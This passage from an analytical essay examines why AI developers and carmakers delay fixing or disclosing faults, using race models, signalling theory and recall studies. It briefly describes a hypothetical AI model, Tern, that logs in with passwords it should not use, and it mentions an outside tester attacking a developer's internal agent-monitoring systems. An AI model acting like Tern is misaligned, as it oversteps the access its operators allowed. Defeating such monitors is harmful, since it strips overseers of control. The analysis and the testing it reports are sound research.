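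Each model leads to the other's conclusion if its assumption about the rival changes. In Tan's example with a prize of 60, a developer whose rival is sure to wait should wait too, since waiting is worth zero and deploying is worth −33. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm facing a rival that never slows down should race. Similarly, in their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where stopping is permanent, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does when the risk is high relative to profits. If the firms can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will quit first.

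A developer choosing between the models should therefore ask whether its rival would notice a delay, how the rival would respond, and how much the developer would lose by coming second. The answers are likely to differ between a chatbot update and a system that could give one company lasting control of the field.

Fudenberg and Koh leave out the developer's own fix. In their model, safety advances at rate *g* no matter how much the firms spend. If a developer could raise *g* by publishing its fix, both firms would become safer and the cutoff for pacing would fall. Keeping the fix secret might protect the developer's lead but would do less to end the race.

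### Progress that rivals cannot see

Outsiders often don't know about a laboratory's best model. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between a firm's internal progress and its public release, during which the rival cannot see that progress. A firm that secretly races throughout a delay of length *L* builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react. The rival may then start racing too, but it never closes the gap.

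With the values from the example and a constant hazard of 0.9 a year above the safety level, pacing can hold only if the delay is at most about seven months. At a hazard of 0.7, the limit is a little over two months. The length of the delay makes no difference below 0.5, where pacing always fails, or at 1 and above, where it can always hold. Hidden progress therefore matters most at intermediate risk, where only the threat of a race keeps the firms pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

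### How much of the haste comes from the contest

A developer in a race has two reasons to go too fast. It wants to win, and it ignores the harm its speed does to its rivals' prospects. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan extends the earlier model of compute allocation to three laboratories. Each chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research during the same period of AI progress. The period lasts longer if they devote less. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future earnings of all three. Finishing the period earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5. For comparison, Gan also calculates the single research share that would be best for the three laboratories together, which a common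 rule could impose.

| Reasons for excess speed | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and ignored harm | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Ignored harm only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction under the common rule. If each laboratory first takes full account of the harm its own research does, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders. If the starting probability is 25 percent instead, the contest's share is 69 percent when it is removed first, 20 percent when it is removed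 second and 44 percent on average, so ignored harm becomes the larger cause.

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that counts only a third of the harm from its speed weights every private gain, including better odds of winning, three times as heavily relative to that harm. Under the common rule, the laboratories accept another month of delay if it lowers the total hazard over the period by 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the loss from discounting. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Ignored harm accounts for 0.5 points of the increase, and the contest accounts for about 7.5.

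Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, then makes the contest strong enough to produce that behaviour, so the contest's large share of that hurdle is not independent evidence about real laboratories. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, which could change the speed under either arrangement. The finding that neither cause alone produces anything close to full racing is more convincing.

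In this model, one laboratory achieves little by being careful alone. If it cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the level set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule would bring. A developer that delays its model for a fix should therefore expect to prevent mainly the harm from that model's own fault, unless its rivals slow down too.

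More safety work can also make laboratories move faster. If every laboratory raises its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, they all speed up, and other research takes the remaining 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limits speed. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because it covers controls and audits but lets each company choose its speed.

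### When nobody knows who leads

Tern's laboratory believes its nearest rival is 10 weeks from release, but it could be wrong. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be ready in 4 weeks or 20. If the laboratory retrains for 8 weeks, it will lose first place only if the rival is 4 weeks away. If first place is worth 100, the expected loss from retraining is 50, so the laboratory would retrain only if it values the fix at more than 50.

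If the laboratory then learns the true date, it will retrain when the rival is 20 weeks away and rush when the rival is 4 weeks away, whether it values the fix at 60 or 40. Learning the date therefore leads a careful laboratory to rush in half of all cases and allows a less careful one to retrain in the other half.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to build a dangerous technology. In the model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close take less care over safety. Which effect is larger depends on how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued in 2016 that a race can become more dangerous when everyone knows the competitors' capabilities, but in their model the slightest lead guarantees victory.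 Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this knowledge increases the danger only when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning, and often reduces it when a small lead matters less.

A developer should expect the strongest pressure to skip a safety fix when it knows that the race is almost tied, because that is when a delay most reduces its chance of winning. Suppose, for example, that a developer's odds of beating its one rival double with each month of head start. A month's delay then lowers its chance of winning by 17 percentage points if the two are level, by 1.5 points if it is six months ahead, and by less than 1 point if it is six months behind.

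Verifying rivals' progress could produce the same pattern. Tan expects that a leader with reliable proof that its rival is far behind would ignore the race and deploy only when the expected value is positive. But a trailing developer that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan suggests sharing the prize to reduce this danger.

These results are compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's argument for transparency. In their model, transparency discourages developers from speeding up because their rivals would quickly notice. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once, so no state can respond to what a rival has done. Developers that could keep watching each other would have more reason to be open than developers that learned their positions only once.

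Publishing the research itself would go further. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication falls short of this because laboratories publish late and keep some work private. Publishing also helps foreign rivals, which the model doesn't include.

### What a leader can afford

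Tern's laboratory could retrain and still be first, as long as the work overran by less than two weeks. A laboratory without a lead can also delay its release to fix a fault, but it will fall further behind.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the most capable technology. If the risk is high enough, the leader gives up its lead for a safer future, holding back until the follower catches up, and then both firms pace. A follower that slows down may increase the danger, because the leader would have to wait longer for it to catch up and might decide to race instead.

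A large enough advantage also lets a developer pursue speed and safety at once. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, calculate how developers divide their compute between performance and safety. If a subsidy makes compute cheap enough for one developer alone, its rivals can barely compete, and it uses the extra compute to make a disaster very unlikely. But if better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe, a smaller subsidy that helps the weaker developer catch up leads both to skimp on safety. These findings assume a fixed prize. A leader that also profited directly from better performance would have less reason to move resources to safety.

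A leader may also be able to offer a laggard a trade. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Stafford and Trager, analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, the leader has reason to offer this deal if the laggard is not too close behind in capability.

Whether a laggard uses a risky technology depends partly on how hostile the rivalry is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. In a more hostile rivalry, a capable laggard may use it while still behind.

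A developer that trails its rivals can't make the whole field safer by delaying its release, but it can still prevent harm from its own model. If Tern were three weeks behind its rival, it would still log in with passwords it shouldn't use, and retraining would protect its customers just as well. The laboratory would lose sales during the delay, but it wouldn't give up a lead.

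## What a costly fix tells outsiders

When a developer delays a model to fix a fault, customers, regulators, investors and rivals may change their opinion of the developer. They can conclude that it is willing to delay a release for safety, and that its model had a fault. Whether the delay helps or hurts its reputation depends largely on which of these they already knew.

Outsiders pay attention to what a developer does because they can't easily check its models. Askell and colleagues compare this to aviation software, whose safety consumers can't evaluate directly either. Economists call it signalling when someone acts partly to show others something they can't observe. The outcome is separating if different types of firm act differently, which lets outsiders tell them apart, and pooling if all types act alike.

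### When a hold shows that a developer is careful

Even an expensive signal is credible only if it costs a careful firm so much less than a careless one that only the careful firm finds it worthwhile.

Suppose outsiders can't tell careful developers from careless ones, but know that 80 percent are careful. Every developer has a model with the same publicly known fault, and fixing it takes a nine-week hold. The hold costs a careful developer 4 and a careless one 9, because more of the careful developer's customers are hospitals and banks, which will wait for a safer model. Being thought careful instead of careless is worth 6.

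If outsiders treat a hold as proof of care, a careful developer gains 2 by holding, while a careless one would lose 3. So only careful developers hold, and outsiders are right to trust the signal. The result changes if the fix is easier or harder.

| Difficulty of the fix | Cost to a careful developer | Cost to a careless developer | Who holds | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as hard | 2 | 4.5 | Both | Nothing |
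| As in the example | 4 | 9 | Only the careful | Who is careful |
| Twice as hard | 8 | 18 | Neither | Nothing |

In the top row, a developer that holds is still only 80 percent likely to be careful, but that reputation is worth 4.8, more than the careless developer's cost. If only half of all developers were careful, a third of the careless ones would hold, and a hold would raise outsiders' confidence that a developer is careful from 50 to 75 percent. Holding fully distinguishes careful developers from careless ones only if the fix is between two-thirds and one and a half times as hard as in the example.

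Outsiders therefore shouldn't assume that a developer is careless just because it hasn't fixed a very hard fault. But they seldom know how hard a fault is, and they can't work it out from the length of a hold. They also can't be sure why a hold does a developer little harm. A developer that lacks the chips to serve its new model, or has no lead to lose, gives up little by waiting, even if it doesn't care much about safety.

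Announcing a hold is also weaker evidence than completing one. The careless developer loses 1 for each week of the hold, so it could copy the first six weeks before its losses exceeded the value of a good reputation.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies signalling theory to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a loss if it backs down, and describes four ways to create them. A developer can tie its hands with a public commitment, as many do with their safety policies. It can accept a sunk cost at the start, such as a large testing facility, or instalment costs over time, such as sustained verification. It can also accept reducible costs, which later benefits may offset, for example by investing in models whose reasoning is easier to interpret.

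One of the report's examples is that Anthropic delayed its first Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The report classed the delay as an instalment cost and took it as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have provoked. Whether that or Amodei's stated doubt about the model's safety explains the delay, it was good evidence of care only if a careless company would have found it more costly, and outsiders can't tell that from the size of Anthropic's own loss. They also can't learn anything from a delay until they know there was a model to release.

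Helen Toner, a co-author of the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time. According to media accounts summarised by Axios (2023), the report was one source of tension between the board and Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom the board removed and later reinstated. This suggests that companies care which of them gets credit for caution.

Investors may reward a developer for skipping a costly fix. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) examines companies whose share prices came under pressure because funds caught up in a 2003 trading scandal owned their shares. Companies with more such owners were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts by cutting research and development. Companies that made these cuts had better share returns when they announced their earnings and performed better in the long run, which fits the idea that the cuts signalled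 strength. Companies that beat the forecasts by a wide margin were less likely to make cuts, presumably because they had no need to signal strength. The study isn't about safety work, but an AI developer that wants to impress investors could have a similar reason to skip the fix and ship on time.

### A fault that only the developer knows about

Now suppose that only the developer knows about the fault, and that a hold would reveal it and reduce the developer's payoff by 3 through lost sales and closer scrutiny. A careful developer would get 6 − 4 − 3 = −1 by holding. If it does nothing, outsiders still think it 80 percent likely to be careful, because they had no reason to expect a hold, and it keeps a reputation worth 4.8. So the careful and careless developers both stay silent.

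If a journalist then publishes the fault, the developer loses the 3 whatever it does, and doing nothing would now make it look careless. A careful developer therefore holds and gains 2. This means a careful developer may work hard on a public fault while leaving a hidden one alone, unless it can fix the hidden one quietly.

The chance of discovery will make the developer come forward only if outsiders punish concealment. If the developer could still win their trust by holding after the discovery, it would end up no worse off than if it had come forward at the start, so it would wait. If outsiders would never trust it again, it should come forward once the chance of discovery exceeds about 74 percent.

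That is a high threshold, and legal protection could lower it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants discussed the disclosure of risks that nobody yet knows how to reduce. They suggested safe-harbour arrangements, which protect those who come forward, because people may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know. In the example, a safe harbour that removed the entire cost of 3 would lower the required chance of discovery to about 36 percent. But a developer that was sure nobody would find the fault would still stay silent, because honesty would be worth 2 and silence 4.8.

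Outside testers can make it more likely that faults are found. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The paper argues that developers who disclose how they use and safeguard models internally can earn more trust than those who say nothing. It adds that some reporting is required by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, among other rules. If every developer has to report its faults, a developer also stands out less for reporting one.

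### What the date of a fix reveals

When the fix is half as hard, it takes four and a half weeks, and careless developers hold their models for just as long. A careful developer could stop them from copying it by holding its model for six weeks. A careless developer would lose 6 by holding that long, as much as a good reputation is worth, while the careful one would lose 2.67. The careful developer's net gain would be 3.33, compared with 2.8 if it held for four and a half weeks and the others copied it. But the extra week and a half would not improve safety.

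In *Real options signaling games with applications to corporate finance*, Grenadier and Malenko (2011) study similar distortions in when a firm invests. In their model, the decision-maker knows more than outsiders about the investment's value, and investing early signals that the value is high. For example, an oil company will drill at a lower oil price if it believes the well is good.

A decision-maker who benefits when outsiders think highly of the project therefore starts too early. Young venture capital firms, for instance, take companies public early to impress the investors they need for their next fund. Decision-makers start too late if they benefit when outsiders think poorly of the project. For example, a firm that has found a profitable market may delay entering it so that a less informed rival won't follow.

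In both cases, outsiders know about these incentives and correctly work out what the project is worth. Decision-makers still distort their timing, because anyone who chose the ideal date would look worse than they are. In a separating outcome, only the most extreme type of decision-maker acts at the ideal time.

For Tern, the more harm the laboratory privately expects from overreach, the sooner it should start retraining, so an early start would reveal that it expected a lot of harm. While the fault is secret, this gives the laboratory a reason to start too late. Once the fault is public, outsiders mainly want to know whether the laboratory takes it seriously, which gives it a reason to start too soon, perhaps without first trying the fix on a small copy. The pressure can reverse when the news comes out, even though the fault hasn't changed. Grenadier and Malenko allow for only one hidden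 fact, but a fix can reveal both how careful the developer is and how bad the fault is. We therefore can't tell from their result which effect is larger unless we know what outsiders are most unsure about.

### Why developers persist with a failing fix

Once a developer has started a fix in public, giving up may also damage its reputation, which the earlier stopping rule left out. *Investment busts, reputation, and the temptation to blend in with the crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2014) adds reputation to a very similar model, in which only a project's manager knows how much it would pay if it succeeded. Because a more valuable project is worth pursuing for longer, outsiders infer from an early exit that the project was less valuable. Managers with less valuable projects therefore stay on longer to look better, and those with more valuable projects stay on even longer so that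 outsiders can tell them apart.

In the example for the stopping rule, a team whose fix would bring $8 million should quit after 3.0 months, and a team whose fix would bring $16 million should quit after 4.7. Suppose outsiders can't tell the two teams apart unless the fix works, and looking like the stronger team is worth $2 million in future budgets. The weaker team would then continue to 4.7 months to protect its reputation, because the extra time has an expected net cost of only about $0.4 million. To distinguish itself, the stronger team would have to continue until about 6.8 months, at an expected loss of about $0.7 million.

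In calculations by Grenadier and colleagues, signalling delays closure by up to 160 percent for the best projects and not at all for the worst. Delays are longer if managers expect an event that will force some projects to close regardless of quality. When the event comes, managers of weak projects can close them too and let outsiders blame the event. In one example, an event that forces 1 percent of projects to close leads to the closure of 10 percent. If it forces 5 percent to close, 17.5 percent of the remaining projects close voluntarily.

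The event doesn't have to be bad for the industry as a whole. Polysilicon, the main raw material in many solar panels, fell from $475 a kilogram in 2008 to less than $40 in 2011. The drop put out of business many firms, including good ones, that relied on other materials, and outsiders couldn't easily tell which failures it had caused. While managers wait for such an event, projects that should have ended accumulate. In the paper's example, every project still running after about five years should already have closed.

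A developer with a failing fix could likewise continue with it until a rival admits that the same method has failed, or until a new rule forces several companies to change their methods. Similar motives might explain why some product recalls come in clusters. Meanwhile, engineers keep working on an approach they no longer believe in, and customers may keep using the faulty model because they expect a repair.

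Shared events can also help by giving managers a chance to quit. In the paper's example, the average manager is best off if such an event is expected about every two years. Regular reviews of every developer's unfinished fixes might serve this purpose, but only if good teams sometimes had to end their projects at a review too. If only bad teams did, quitting at a review would be as embarrassing as quitting at any other time. Publishing test results throughout the work would also weaken the incentive to persist, because outsiders would no longer have to judge a team by when it quit.

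### Why success makes later bad news harder to admit

A laboratory may also announce that a fix has succeeded and later learn that it failed. Suppose the retrained Tern is on sale and only the laboratory sees the logs that would show it overreaching. Outsiders become more confident in the fix each month the laboratory keeps selling Tern.

*Experimenting with Career Concerns* (Halac and Kremer, 2020) analyses managers in this position. Its main example is a bank that learns a loan is bad when the borrower defaults, but can hide this by extending the loan. The paper finds that a manager who gets bad news before a threshold date ends the project at once, while one who gets it later carries on as if nothing had happened.

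Suppose that bad news arrives at a rate of λ if the project is bad and never if it is good. If outsiders start with confidence μ₀ that it is good, then after a time *t* in which the manager would have quit on any bad news, their confidence is

μ₀ / (μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)e^(−λ*t*)).

Let *L* be the expected yearly loss on a project known to be bad, and *R* the yearly value of having outsiders' full confidence. Quitting reduces that confidence to zero, so the manager will hide bad news once confidence exceeds *L*/*R*. In one of Halac and Kremer's examples, outsiders start at 60 percent confidence (μ₀), λ is 1.8, *L* is 1.05 and *R* is 1.2. Confidence then reaches the 87.5 percent threshold in about ten months, if time is measured in years. If outsiders start at 80 percent, it takes less than four months.

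A manager with a good initial reputation will therefore be honest for less time. Halac and Kremer prove that, when there is such a date, the total loss from keeping bad projects going increases with initial confidence, even though higher confidence means that fewer projects are bad.

An imperfect public test at the start can also increase this loss. A good result raises outsiders' confidence, so the manager starts hiding bad news earlier. A bad result has the opposite effect, but if the test is imprecise enough, the harm from good results outweighs the benefit from bad ones. A perfect test would eliminate this loss, because the manager could then do nothing to change outsiders' beliefs.

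These results don't apply to a team that is still looking for a fix, since it learns from success and grows more pessimistic the longer it goes without any. The manager of such a team also tends to continue too long, but in this case public information at the start always helps. An early, imprecise outside evaluation could therefore be useful while Tern's engineers are still searching, but harmful once the laboratory claims to have succeeded.

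The basic model assumes the manager can hide a failure forever, which would be difficult with a million customer tasks a week. Halac and Kremer say their results would be similar if bad news sometimes became public, except that the manager would eventually have to stop. For Tern, the damage done before then could be serious.

### Why a rival may not believe a warning

If a developer warns its rivals about a fault, they may be able to fix it in their own models. But they have reason to doubt the warning, because the developer benefits if they slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, studies two laboratories in this position. Each has private evidence about an AI risk and decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

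The paper finds that the laboratories can fall into a hysteresis trap, in which they stay on their current course despite strong evidence for changing it. Both fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even a compelling warning doesn't lead them to act together.

Suppose, for example, that a safety project costs each of two laboratories 2 and saves it a loss of 10 if the danger is real. A laboratory that acts alone also loses 6 because its rival gets ahead. If both act, the project is worthwhile once the danger is at least 20 percent likely, but a laboratory that expects to act alone will wait until it is 80 percent likely. If the danger seems 50 percent likely and each laboratory expects to act alone, neither acts, although each would gain 3 on average if both did.

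Sharing evidence could help the two laboratories act together, but only if each believes what the other shares. The paper's other main result is that a laboratory can undermine this trust by choosing what to disclose so that a warning looks more severe. Suppose that a model with a serious fault fails half of all tests, a model with a mild fault fails a tenth, and the rival thinks the two faults equally likely. If the rival sees the model fail a randomly chosen test, it should raise its probability that the fault is serious from 50 to 83 percent. But if the laboratory ran ten tests and chose to show only a failed one, the rival should raise it to just 61 percent, because even a model with a mild fault would probably fail at least one of the ten.

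A rival that doesn't know how many tests there were has to allow for this kind of selection, so even a laboratory that ran a single test and reported it honestly would have trouble convincing its rival. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. In the example, if the rival ran one random test of its own after seeing the selected failure, and the model failed again, the rival's belief would rise to 88 percent.

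Giving a rival that much access could reveal trade secrets or help people misuse the model. Participants in the workshop covered by *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* favoured a tiered system, in which companies would share general findings widely and give sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. Such a body could also check whether a laboratory had left out the tests its model passed.

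A real accident would be harder to dismiss as manipulation. But Tan argues that a limited disaster would do little to slow a race for AGI unless it was severe enough to change what developers stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make them liable for harm.

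## Evidence from delayed product recalls

Carmakers have had to decide when to admit a fault far more often than AI developers have. US law requires companies that recall cars to give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a dated account of how they reached the decision. Researchers use these accounts to measure recall delay, the time between when a firm learns of a defect and when it recalls the product.

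A carmaker can announce a recall before it has a repair to offer, so recall delay is better evidence of why firms put off admitting a fault than of why they put off fixing one. The Boeing and Takata cases are more useful for understanding delayed fixes, because nobody knew at first how long a fix would take.

### How long carmakers take to recall

In *The Recall Decision Exposed*, Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) searched 82,785 documents to establish dates for 2,120 recalls by 27 manufacturers between 2009 and 2018. They took the first date in each manufacturer's account as the day it became aware of the defect. The average delay ranged from 124 days for Jaguar to 733 for Suzuki. Delays also varied a lot within each company, and those for GM's 198 recalls ranged from 5 to 2,581 days.

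Delays were longer for recalls that covered more vehicles and for those in which NHTSA had intervened. Reluctance to make expensive recalls could explain both patterns, but a widespread defect may also take longer to trace, and NHTSA has no need to intervene when a company acts quickly. These averages therefore can't show how much of the delay was due to reluctance. Suppliers don't seem to be the main cause. The 47 percent of recalls that involved them took more steps but not necessarily more time.

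The awareness dates come from the firms. Astvansh and colleagues checked them against 1.6 million complaints from car owners and found only 21 recalls where somebody had reported the defect before the manufacturer's stated awareness date. Using the earlier dates would add 4.5 days to the average delay. The check wouldn't catch a firm that found a defect in its own tests and left that out of its account.

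Eilert and colleagues (2017) found that carmakers took longer to recall cars with more severe defects. The researchers had expected the opposite, according to the Darla Moore School of Business (2017), where several of them worked. They studied 381 NHTSA investigations, which led to 201 recalls between 1999 and 2012, and measured the time to recall from the opening of each investigation.

Their sample leaves out every recall that a carmaker made before NHTSA opened an investigation. If a company finds failing brakes and recalls the cars within a week, that recall isn't in the data. The severe defects in the sample are ones the company disputed, hadn't understood or hadn't noticed. The finding is good evidence that severity doesn't speed up these cases, but it doesn't show that carmakers are slowest to fix their worst faults in general. The choice of starting date also affects the measured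 delay. Toyota's average delay was the shortest in Eilert's data, at 214 days, but one of the longer ones in Astvansh and colleagues' data, at 429 days.

Hora, Bapuji and Roth studied 528 American toy recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008, according to strategy+business. They didn't know when each firm learned of the defect, so they measured the time to recall from the day the toy first went on sale. Firms recalled toys with design flaws sooner than toys with manufacturing defects. One possible reason is that a design flaw is present in every unit, whereas after a manufacturing error the firm has to work out which units are bad.

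### The penalty for going first

*Hiding in the Herd* examines 3,117 American car recalls over 48 years to see whether one company's recall prompts others. It uses a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. In its usual form, the rate of recalls at time *t* is

μ + Σ α e^(−β(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

where μ is the background rate, the sum runs over the dates *t*ᵢ of all earlier recalls, α is the jump in the rate after each one, and β determines how quickly the jump fades.

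The study finds that 73 percent of recalls occur in clusters. A cluster forms after 16 days without a recall. On average, it lasts 34 days and contains 7.6 recalls after the first. The stock-market penalty is up to 67 percent larger for the company that starts a cluster than for those that follow. A firm that would lose $200 million of market value by following could therefore lose as much as $334 million by leading. The followers' advantage shrinks as the cluster gets older, and the leader's penalty grows with the time since the last cluster ended.

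George Ball, one of the study's authors, told the Kelley School of Business that carmakers delay recall announcements, consciously or not, until they can hide them among others. Managers have the same motive in the theory that they wait for a shared event before closing a failing project. But carmakers could also announce recalls within days of each other because a supplier shipped the same faulty part to several of them.

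Even if every cluster formed because companies were hiding behind another company's recall, that motive would explain only short delays. The study's figures imply that a new cluster began about every two months on average, so a company waiting for another to go first would usually have waited only weeks. Many of the delays that Astvansh and colleagues measured lasted more than a year.

Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) found a penalty for acting early that doesn't depend on what other companies do. They compared share prices around recalls of American consumer products from 1996 to 2007. Proactive recalls hurt the share price more than passive ones, whatever the type of firm or product. Their explanation is that investors take a quick response to mean the firm expects large losses. A prompt recall may also show that a company is careful, but investors in these data seem to have given more weight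 to what it suggested about the severity of the fault.

The losses from announcing a recall are large enough to influence managers. A preliminary draft by Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013), *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain*, covers 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and other products from 2006 to 2010. The recalling firm lost an average of 1.72 percent of its market value, or about $286 million, over the 11 days around the announcement. Its rivals' shares also fell slightly instead of benefiting from the recall, perhaps because investors expected stricter rules for the whole industry.

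### Why a firm that expects to delay also investigates less

Mao, Dong and Lee model the timing of a recall in *Before It's Too Late*. A manufacturer notices a possible defect in a car it is still selling and investigates. If the defect turns out to be serious, the manufacturer chooses when to announce a recall. Bad publicity from the recall will reduce later sales, so the manufacturer may prefer to sell more cars first. But it will then have more cars to recall, and the regulator may punish it for waiting.

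In simplified notation, the manufacturer keeps delaying as long as

*mG* > *cs* + δ′(*d*).

Here *m* is the profit on each car, and *G* is the number of extra cars the firm sells over the life of the model by staying silent for another month. Each recalled car costs *c* in repair and compensation, and *s* is the number of cars sold that month. The last term is the extra penalty for another month's delay when the firm has already known about the defect for *d* months.

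Suppose *m* is $2,000 and *G* is 6,000, so a month's silence brings in $12 million. If the firm sells 10,000 cars a month and *c* is $800, the month also adds $8 million to the cost of the recall. Before any penalty, the firm gains $4 million by staying quiet. If *c* were $1,500, the month would add $15 million to the cost, and the firm would announce at once. Firms therefore delay when their profit margin is high compared with the cost of a recall, and when publicity would hurt their sales most.

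A firm is also more likely to delay a recall if it notices the defect early. When a new model sells only 2,000 cars a month, each month of delay adds just $1.6 million to the cost of the eventual recall. Once the model is selling well, each month of delay puts many more defective cars on the road.

Now suppose that the penalty for another month is $1 million after one month of known delay, $2 million after two, and so on. With *c* at $800, the firm announces the recall four months after it confirms the defect. If it finishes the investigation a month sooner, the penalties and the recall both start a month sooner, which costs the firm $4 million.

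Such a firm's only financial reason to investigate quickly is the chance that the defect is minor. Suppose learning this a month earlier would save $6 million. If the defect is serious with probability *p*, finishing the investigation a month earlier is worth 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p* million dollars. That is $3 million when *p* is 30 percent, $1 million when it is 50 percent, and negative above 60 percent. So early evidence of a serious defect gives the firm a reason to investigate less, when the public would want it to investigate more.

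A firm that plans to recall immediately has the opposite incentive, because each week it saves reduces the number of cars it has to repair.

The 2021 summary of *Before It's Too Late* points out that noticing a defect earlier need not lead to an earlier recall. A firm that notices a problem after three months of sales may have only a handful of complaints to work from. If it then needs ten months to identify the defect, it finishes in month 13. If it had first noticed the problem in month 6, with more broken cars to examine, it might have needed only five months and finished in month 11. Mao, Dong and Lee find that the outcome depends on how quickly the firm learns and on the penalty for delay.

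If penalties start when the firm confirms a defect, the firm also has an incentive to pretend it is still investigating. In the model, a regulator can reduce this incentive by penalising long investigations as well as late recalls, though the right balance is hard to set. It can also impose a large fixed penalty when it finds evidence of concealment. Toyota paid $17.35 million for late recalls in 2009 and 2010, but $1.2 billion in 2014 to settle a criminal charge of hiding defects from the public.

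Mao, Dong and Lee report that data from the car industry support the model's implications. But delay isn't always the most profitable choice. *Automotive Recall Decision Making*, a Drexel University dissertation, finds that owners have fewer cars repaired when a recall comes late, which leaves the company liable for more accidents. It concludes that carmakers can reduce their total costs by recalling cars sooner. In the notation above, this makes *c* larger than a firm might think if it counted only the price of the parts.

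### Uncertainty, debt and reputation

A firm can also delay because it doesn't know whether it has a defect. *Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry* (Jia, 2024) analysed the text of owners' complaints before 991 American recalls between 1993 and 2019. Carmakers acted faster when the complaints closely matched the defect that eventually led to the recall. They acted more slowly when the complaints pointed to many different problems, and this effect was stronger when the complaints described a more severe defect.

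Jia's results are what one would expect if engineers were trying to make sense of confusing reports, which would be an innocent explanation for some of the delay that Eilert's team found. But ambiguous complaints would also help a reluctant company by making its decision to wait easier to defend.

A dispute over airbag inflators made by the American supplier ARC shows how hard it can be to establish a rare defect. Krisher (2024) reports that NHTSA wanted carmakers to recall inflators that could explode and throw metal fragments at people in the car. One had killed a woman after a minor crash in 2021. Several carmakers replied that years of investigation hadn't established a systemic defect, and some said that none of the millions of inflators in their cars had ruptured from the cause NHTSA had identified. NHTSA answered that the only way to find out which inflators will rupture is for them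 to deploy in a crash.

Only inflators that have deployed provide evidence about the risk of rupture, so the carmakers' millions of inflators are less reassuring than they sound. Under the rule used earlier for Tern's tests, even 3,000 deployments without a rupture would be consistent with a failure rate of one in a thousand.

Xie (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, finds that carmakers delayed large safety recalls when they had long-term debt to refinance. Investors charge more to lend to a company in trouble, so a company saves money by borrowing before it announces a defect. Honest uncertainty about the defect can't easily explain this pattern. The companies had set the debt's maturity dates when they issued it, well before the recalls, so the defects themselves are unlikely to have caused the coincidence. Xie also finds that NHTSA didn't time its investigations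 around the companies' debts. Xie calls the effect economically large in the paper's summary but doesn't give its size there, so we can't compare it with the weeks that a firm might gain by hiding in a cluster.

Debt can also contribute to the defects. Kini and colleagues find that firms with more debt are more likely to have recalls, which fits the theory that companies close to bankruptcy cut costs in ways that lower quality. An indebted company may therefore have more defects to admit and a stronger reason to delay admitting them.

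The stock-market results suggest that concern for reputation discourages early recalls, but publicity can make silence more damaging to a company's reputation. Astvansh, Wang and Shi, in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, compared monthly news coverage with recalls at 22 carmakers from June 2009 to December 2020. More news about the safety of a company's cars led to more voluntary recalls, especially when the coverage was negative. The effect was weaker for companies whose cars had good ratings in the press.

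Press attention had this effect only for severe defects, and not for recalls that followed an NHTSA investigation. If firms had been issuing recalls for severe defects as soon as they understood them, press attention should have made little difference, unless reporters told them something new. The study used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of the news coverage from the effect of the defects themselves, so the result is fairly good evidence that managers had some choice over when to act.

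### Two repairs that took longer than expected

Carmakers usually have a repair ready soon after they announce a recall. NHTSA (2026) gives figures for recalls between 2021 and 2025. The last column is calculated from its totals.

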